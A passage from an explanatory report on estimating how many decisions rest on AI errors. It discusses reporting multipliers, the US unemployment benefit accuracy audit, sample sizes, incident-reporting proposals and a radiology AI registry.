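Mengesha and colleagues used an older reporting rate for consumer fraud to estimate the number of victims of a kind of cryptocurrency fraud that often uses AI-generated media. According to research based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of American consumer organisation. That implies about 20 victims for each complaint. The FBI received roughly 42,000 complaints about the cryptocurrency fraud in 2024, so the researchers estimated that it had around 850,000 victims.

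The true multiplier could be much lower. The 42,000 complaints involved $5.8 billion, or about $138,000 each, and someone who loses that much is more likely to complain than someone who paid too much for a diet pill that didn't work. The multiplier could also be higher, because the 4.8% covers complaints to many organisations, while the 42,000 went to only one. The researchers had little confidence in the result and did not use it to classify the trend.

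For similar reasons, the ratio of almost 90 from the hospital file reviews is not a sound multiplier for reports of AI errors. A council's files contain fewer traces of harm than a hospital's, and a clerk may face different consequences than a nurse for reporting a mistake. The vehicle data don't provide a constant multiplier either, because news-based counts did not rise and fall with California's official collision counts.

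Multipliers can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. The authors suspect the second effect is much stronger, in which case last year's multiplier would be too low this year. Abraham and colleagues adjust incident counts for reporting delays, use of the technology and public attention. These adjustments can make the trend in reported events more accurate, but they do not recover events that nobody reported.

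Some collections contain no count that can sensibly be multiplied to produce an estimate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single research site. It also records a coordinated attack once, regardless of the number of victims. The paper states that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence.

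### What the published totals count

An organisation deciding where to improve its checks should multiply the rates for each step, measured on its own staff and tasks. Capture-recapture is worth trying within a single field if individual cases can be matched across different kinds of records, such as patients' complaints and a review of hospital files. Multipliers suit a regulator that has audited some offices and receives reports from similar ones. The most honest way to report a national total is to give upper and lower limits, even if they are far apart, because most decisions leave no trace of AI.

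The best-known published total leaves out most of this. In 2026 the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 91% of the answers were correct when Google used its Gemini 3 model. The *Times* combined this rate with Google's five trillion searches a year and reported tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

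Other outlets derived different totals from the same study. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or about 500 billion a year, which is 10% of all searches. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) gave 225 billion a year, the total that a 9% error rate would produce if only half of all searches led to an overview. The test could not be used to measure the share of searches that lead to an overview, because Oumi repeated a search several times if no overview appeared.

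Oumi also took its questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult for AI models, so the error rate may not apply to ordinary searches. Google said the study had "serious holes". The Decoder noted that the study did not examine whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. The totals also count wrong answers, not how often people read, believed or acted on them.

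No published estimate of the total number of decisions based on AI errors appears to meet the standards of any of these methods. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for conversations about suicide comes closest in method, because they state every input and how uncertain they think it is. But it covers one subject in one country, and it counts chatbots' replies, not what people did afterwards.

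## What would reliable data require?

If one organisation collected all the figures from the same decisions, researchers would not have to combine rates from mismatched studies. Unemployment benefit decisions would be a good place to start. Agencies must follow written rules, so reviewers have a firmer standard than doctors do when judging a colleague's diagnosis. American states already re-examine a random sample of these decisions every week.

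### An audit that began in 1988

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains how this audit works. Every week, each state draws random samples of the benefits it paid and the claims it refused. Investigators then recheck each sampled claim, using the agency's records and information from the claimant, employers and others, such as doctors. If the decision was wrong, they record the cause and who was responsible.

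Each state reviews at least 360 or 480 payments a year, depending on its size. It also reviews at least 150 refusals in each of three categories: past earnings, how the person lost the job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. In the 2024 results, investigators had completed about 46,000 cases, or 98% of those that qualified.

They managed this although many claimants did not reply. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B*, the error rate for payments in the year to June 2023 was about 14% when the claimant answered the questionnaire and 25% when the claimant did not. An audit that relied on replies would have missed much of the problem. Failing to reply can itself affect eligibility, which may explain part of the gap. The overall rate was about 16%, or 3,751 of 23,311 cases. The department's table gives 39%, apparently because someone added the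 two percentages, but readers can correct this because the table also includes the counts.

The audit measures wrong decisions of every kind. It cannot show how many were based on AI errors, because investigators do not record whether the agency used AI.

### From a single claim to a published rate

Suppose a benefits agency makes a million decisions a year with an AI system that summarises each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. To add AI errors to its audit, the agency would first have to define what it is counting. Mengesha and colleagues suggest doing this with a question that specifies four things: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which event counts, and over what period. The agency could ask, "Among benefit decisions in which a caseworker saw AI output, how many per quarter had the wrong outcome because that output was wrong?"

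The agency would still have to decide whether an overpayment of five dollars counts. It should also separately count refusals that were correct but gave a false reason supplied by the AI. If it later changes the definition, it can apply the old and new versions to the same cases for a few months, so readers can see how much the new wording changed the rate.

For each decision, the agency's software would save the AI output, the model version, the caseworker's choice and the time. Santoro argues that better logging could close a similar gap in hospital records. In some randomly chosen cases, caseworkers would also enter a provisional decision before seeing the AI output. As in the dermatology experiment, this would show how often people abandon a correct answer.

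The log would not record a caseworker's use of a chatbot on a private phone. The agency could promise not to punish staff who declare such use, but some would still not declare it. Reviewers should therefore sample from all decisions, including those with no recorded use of AI.

Before a reviewer saw a sampled case, someone else would remove the AI output and any sign that the agency had used AI. The reviewer would investigate the claim and decide what the outcome should have been. A second reviewer would independently check every decision the first considered wrong and some of those the first considered right. Only then would anyone open the log and sort the case:

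| | Agency decided correctly | Agency decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| AI output was right | No error | The caseworker ignored or misread good advice |
| AI output was wrong | Near miss, if the caseworker noticed | Possible decision based on an AI error |

The bottom-right cell is marked "possible" because the caseworker might have made the same mistake alone. The provisional decisions would settle this for some cases. To find the overall effect, the agency would need a comparison group of randomly chosen caseworkers who work without the AI. Randomly choosing caseworkers is better than randomly choosing claims, because a caseworker who uses the AI for half of their claims may apply what they learn from it to the rest.

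Caseworkers would also need a confidential way to report near misses. The log can show that someone rejected a recommendation, but it can't show what made them suspicious or that a colleague stopped a letter just before it went out. Near misses are much more common than serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

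Each quarter, the agency would publish the number of decisions, how many involved AI, how many it sampled, how many reviews it completed, and how many errors of each kind the reviewers confirmed. It would give these figures for each version of the model, with a margin of error.

### How many decisions would reviewers have to check?

To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no event. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no event in *n* such cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit for the rate is about 3/*n* when reviewers find no event.

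The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024) says that each state investigates an average of 907 cases a year. If a state found no decisions based on AI errors in that many cases, it could conclude only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 300.

Estimating a rate takes many more cases than ruling one out. For a margin of error equal to a fraction *r* of the rate itself, the number needed is

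*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *r*²).

For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of 20%, this gives 3.84 × 0.999 ÷ (0.001 × 0.04), or about 96,000 cases. Such a sample would contain about 96 events. Precision depends mostly on the number of events, so the rarer the event, the more cases reviewers must read:

| True rate | Cases without an event needed to rule it out | Cases needed to estimate it within 50% | Cases needed to estimate it within 20% |
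|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | About 140 | About 860 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 1,500 | About 9,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 15,400 | About 96,000 |

If about one in 1,000 decisions is wrong, reviewers who mistakenly flag one in 1,000 correct decisions will roughly double the estimated error rate, so a second reviewer should check every apparent error.

The agency could reduce the work by sampling high-risk decisions more heavily. The log would help identify them, for example by recording when a caseworker reversed a provisional decision after seeing the AI output. Suppose that 50,000 of the million decisions are high-risk and include 800 of the 1,000 decisions based on AI errors. The other 950,000 include the remaining 200.

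| | Decisions | Reviewed | Errors found (typical) | Each reviewed case represents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 50,000 | 12,000 | 192 | 4.17 decisions | 800 |
| Other | 950,000 | 27,000 | 6 | 35.2 decisions | 211 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 39,000 | 198 | – | 1,011 |

The estimated rate is 1,011 in a million, close to the true 1,000. The margin of error is again about 20%, but reviewers read 39,000 cases instead of 96,000. Without the weights in the fifth column, the agency would divide 198 by 39,000 and report a rate of 0.5%, about five times the true rate.

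Reviewers read 27,000 low-risk decisions to find six errors, but if they skipped these decisions, nobody would notice a new version of the AI starting to fail on routine claims. The method also saves little work if the agency is bad at predicting which decisions are risky.

The comparison group has a different purpose, so its size has to be calculated separately. If 16% of decisions are wrong without AI, as in the audit of payments, the agency would need to review about 5,000 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 14%, and more if some caseworkers make far more mistakes than others. To detect a rise of only 0.1 percentage points, it would need more than two million cases in each group. The comparison can therefore show whether the AI makes decisions much better or worse overall, but reviewers have to trace individual cases to find rare errors.

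### Which proposals would produce a rate?

Most proposals for better data on AI failures concern reports, not random samples. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine American industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and sets out seven choices for anyone designing a reporting system:

- whether its purpose is to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
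- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, rights or security
- whether it includes hazards and near misses or only harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

The seven choices constrain each other. People are unlikely to voluntarily report their mistakes to an organisation that can fine them, so Wei and Heim suggest that learning from mistakes and holding people accountable may need separate systems. None of the choices concerns how often people use the AI, so a country could get all seven right and have a better count of incidents but still not know the rate at which they occur.

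In the United States, there is little agreement on a single reporting system even for cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes common minimum standards and three routes for reports. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could report what the organisations left out. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

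This would probably uncover many more incidents than any one route. If the reports allowed researchers to match individual cases, they could also see how much the routes overlap, although an error that nobody noticed would be missing from all three. Dixon and Frase also suggest automatic recording, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Saving data only after an incident would help explain the cause, but calculating an incident rate would also require counting the uses in which nothing went wrong.

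The OECD has tried to make reports from different countries comparable. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 pieces of information for each report. The seven compulsory ones are a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. One option for the connection is "overreliance", which would help researchers find decisions based on AI errors.

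But the system's name and version are optional, so researchers may be unable to tell whether an update fixed a problem. An optional question about how widely the organisation uses the system has answers ranging from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment", so a company that used a system 1,000 times could give the same answer as one that used it ten million times.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

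People who propose voluntary reporting often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers send accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

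Even so, two million reports cannot be turned into an error rate, because the regulator knows how many flights take off but not what share of mistakes pilots report.

Reports can come close to a full count for some events. The full version of Wei and Heim's paper cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems. Dividing those reports by the number of flights would give a rate only slightly too low. Bird strikes often leave a mark on the aircraft, and crew, mechanics and air traffic staff can all report them. Cases where a caseworker believes a false AI summary are harder to count because they leave no such mark.

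The model has also failed on American railways. NASA runs a similar system there too, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it did not work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join, since they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. A benefits agency might do better, because its caseworkers all work under the same rules and their employer could promise not to punish them for reporting near misses.

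| Approach | What it would collect | Does it count uses of AI? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim's seven choices | Depends on the choices | No | A better count |
| Dixon and Frase's three routes | Reports from organisations and the public | Only if automatic logs cover every use | A better count |
| OECD framework | Up to 29 details of each incident | No | A more comparable count |
| Aviation's confidential reports | Mistakes and hazards that staff describe | No | Evidence about causes |
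| Existing benefits audit | A random sample of decisions | No, but it counts all payments and refusals | A rate of wrong decisions |
| The same audit with AI logs | The sample plus the AI output | Yes | A rate of decisions based on AI errors |

### A radiology registry that measures agreement

The closest working pilot is Assess-AI, a radiology registry run by the American College of Radiology. Participating hospitals submit their AI tools' results and their radiologists' reports on the same scans. The registry calculates how often the two agree and compares each hospital with others. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* say that it also tracks software versions. It covers 12 uses, including the detection of bleeding in the skull and blood clots in the lungs (American College of Radiology (2026)).

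A registry that compares an AI tool's results with radiologists' reports records the total number of scans, which incident databases lack, and lets hospitals investigate individual disagreements. But because the radiologist's report is the standard for judging the AI, an error that the radiologist accepts counts as agreement. Suppose an AI tool is wrong on 500 of 10,000 scans. Radiologists correct 400 of the errors and accept 100, so the registry shows 96% agreement. If they become less careful and accept 300, agreement rises to 98%, and the tool appears to have improved even though the number of accepted errors has tripled.

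A language model extracts the findings from the radiologists' reports and can introduce further mistakes. The college acknowledges this and calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth". To find the AI errors that radiologists accepted, a second radiologist would have to read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI result or the first report.

The registry was also still small when Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were participating fully and dozens more were preparing to join. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, found in a simulation that hospitals could monitor AI tools from outside suppliers in real time. Their system also tracks agreement between people and AI, so it needs the same independent check. Many hospitals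 do not yet monitor their AI. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, ten participants were not monitoring theirs, in many cases because they were still testing it.

### Cost and privacy

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Operations Guide* (2013) puts the time for one investigation at 9.11 hours. At that rate, 96,000 cases would take about 875,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 490 people. The weighted sample of 39,000 would take about 355,000 hours, which is still a lot for one agency but less than the roughly 420,000 hours a year that the existing national audit already takes by the same calculation.

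States could save money by adding the AI output and model version to the cases they already review. If all 46,000 reviewed decisions involved AI and 1 in 1,000 rested on an AI error, investigators would find about 46 such decisions. The margin of error would be about 30% either way, or somewhat more after weighting the samples. The states would still have to pay for the logs, the extra reviewers and the comparison group.

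The existing audit also partly addresses privacy concerns, because names and social security numbers stay with the state and the U.S. Department of Labor publishes only totals. AI logs are harder to make anonymous, because a summary of someone's claim may mention an illness or a dispute with a named employer. The agency could keep the text on its own computers, let reviewers read it there, and send only their coded verdicts to the national database.

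### Legal exposure

An agency that records its errors creates evidence for people who want to sue it. Wei and Heim report that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court.

A law could protect voluntary reports of near misses while leaving the ordinary case file open to the claimant. It should not protect a reviewer's finding that the agency wrongly refused someone benefits, because keeping that secret would shield the agency and harm the claimant. Under the existing audit, states correct wrongful refusals when the law allows, which is a sensible approach.

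### When officials want a low rate

A measured error rate can become unreliable when money depends on it, as happened with American food benefits. The federal government paid bonuses to states with low or falling error rates and could fine those with high rates. Virginia's social services department admitted in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice that it had hired a consultant who trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find decisions correct. According to the agriculture department's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2021), the methods involved reporting errors as correct or removing them from the sample. Virginia received bonuses for three years as a result. The Justice Department alleged that other states had also biased their reviews on the consultant's advice.

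Officials would face the same temptation in an audit of AI errors, especially if they had just spent a large sum on the software. The unemployment audit already has some safeguards. The U.S. Department of Labor supplies the random numbers that determine which cases a state must review, and publishes how many cases the state sampled, excluded and completed. But the investigators still work for the state whose decisions they judge. An outside team should repeat some of their reviews, and could add cases with known errors to test the investigators, as airports test screeners with fake threats. Not paying bonuses for a low error rate would also help.

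Organisations can also exploit the definition of what counts. Some American states once exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Similarly, an agency could reduce its reported rate by calling its AI system "decision support" and excluding it from the count. If reviewers sample all decisions, they will at least find the wrong ones.

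### Who holds the logs?

Developers may refuse to reveal how their models work, and Dixon and Frase expect companies to object to automatic recording for that reason. The benefits agency needs a copy of what its own caseworkers saw, not details of how the model works, and it can make providing that copy a condition of buying the software. It should also require the supplier to announce every change of model, because a supplier can update a system without changing its name.

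This solution works only for organisations that record their decisions. Surveys and diary studies with volunteers would remain the main sources of data on people who consult a chatbot at home.

### Models that change before the results arrive

Under the Labor Department's standard, states should finish 95% of payment cases within 90 days. If the agency replaced its AI model every three months, some results from a version's last weeks would arrive about three months after the agency had stopped using it. Each version would also account for only a quarter of the year's 39,000 reviews, which would double the margin of error from 20% to about 40%.

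The agency could still publish the annual rate for the whole service, including its software, caseworkers and checks. This rate matters most to claimants, and it can remain informative even when no single model version lasts long. When a new model arrives, the agency could keep a random group of caseworkers on the old one for a few weeks, if the supplier allows it. Comparing the two groups would show whether the new model makes a large difference, but a few weeks of cases would not reveal a small change in a rare error.

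Weekly sampling helps too. The department argues that investigators work better when staff still remember a case, and that continuous sampling exposes faults in the data before they spoil a whole year's data. Weekly sampling can also catch a sudden failure after an update, which a study every few years might miss.

### Who could run it?

For unemployment benefits, the Labor Department could add the AI questions to its national audit, and state agencies could keep the logs. The audit continued for the 2025 results, with the same sample sizes for payments (U.S. Department of Labor). A separate body with no power to punish should receive the near-miss reports, as NASA does for aviation. Wei and Heim point out that regulators may also avoid looking for incidents that would reflect badly on them, so the outside team that repeats the reviews should not answer to the department.

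In hospitals, a professional body such as the American College of Radiology could collect the data, and radiologists from other hospitals could reread the sampled scans. The college already has the software versions and the AI results, so it would mainly need to add the blind second readings. If radiologists accept AI errors on 1% of scans, as in the invented example, about 9,500 second readings would be enough to estimate that share to within 20% of its value.
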